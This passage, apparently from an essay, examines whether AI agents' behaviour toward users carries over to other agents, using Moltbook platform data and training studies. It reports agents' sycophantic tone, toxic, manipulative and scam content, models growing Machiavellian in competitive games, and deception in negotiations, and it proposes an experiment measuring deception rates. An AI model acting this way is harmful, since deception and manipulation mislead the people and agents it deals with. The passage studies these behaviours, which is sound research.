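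The evidence that explicit steps work is weaker still. The March checklist told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, previously only a recommendation. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell slightly. The checklist also made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, yet post authors took part in about 13% of their own threads both before and after. The researchers had only four days of data after the change. The clearest apparent effect was that the number of posts fell by nearly half after the checklist told agents not to post just because it had been a while.

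Whatever the rules, the agents kept describing themselves in similar ways, using much the same vocabulary in every community and writing in a sycophantic tone. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the models. If they are right, a platform's rules can affect how much agents do without changing habits that come from the models.

### From users to other agents

Developers want assistants to be honest and considerate with users. Harris held that what children learn at home has little effect on how they behave elsewhere. If models are similar, an assistant that is honest and considerate with users may not treat other agents the same way.

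But by her account, a child in an unfamiliar place starts from the most similar earlier experience, so a model that has mostly dealt with users would probably treat other agents much like users at first. Its weights do not change while it works, so it has little chance to learn to behave differently with agents unless its developer trains it on interactions with them or it keeps notes.

Several findings suggest that habits do carry over. On Moltbook, 18.3% of agents described themselves as helpers or assistants, while their owners' profiles more often used words like "founder" and "crypto". The researchers classified only 0.01% of comments as disagreeing with the post or comment they answered. An assistant trained to be agreeable with users might also be agreeable with other agents, but many comments had nothing to do with the post, and the method may have missed some disagreements. The Olmo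 result is better evidence that the effects of training can extend beyond its examples, but that test involved users, not agents.

Other findings suggest that habits carry over only partly. When Song and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning in 2025, the gap between the models' results alone and with other agents often widened. In a 2026 study by Nief and colleagues, a student model showed its new preference much less often without the instruction used in its training. In competitive games with other agents, some models became more Machiavellian, while another hardly changed.

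Moltbook also had plenty of bad behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 27.6% of posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious, which is far from how developers want assistants to treat users. But ten accounts produced about a fifth of this material. Nearly half of the posts and comments about economics were classified as malicious, a category that includes scams, and people may have told their agents to post those. The researchers did not test how the same models behaved with users, so the figure cannot show that good conduct with users failed to carry over to Moltbook.

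Researchers could test directly whether good behavior carries over from users to other agents by training a model to behave well with users only, then comparing it with an untrained copy. Suppose the untrained copy deceives users in 40% of cases and agents in 40%, while the trained model deceives users in 10% and agents in 25%. Deception has fallen by 30 points with users and 15 with agents, so half of the improvement has carried over. The researchers would need to give both models the same tasks and change only who is asking, because agents often deal with one another in games or negotiations, where a model would be more likely to deceive users too.

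If little carried over, a developer could also train agents together and score how they treat one another. Parents have no real equivalent, because a group of teenagers behaves differently when a parent joins it. But the scores would have to come from people or from a judge the developer has checked, and training would cover only the kinds of contact the developer thought to include.
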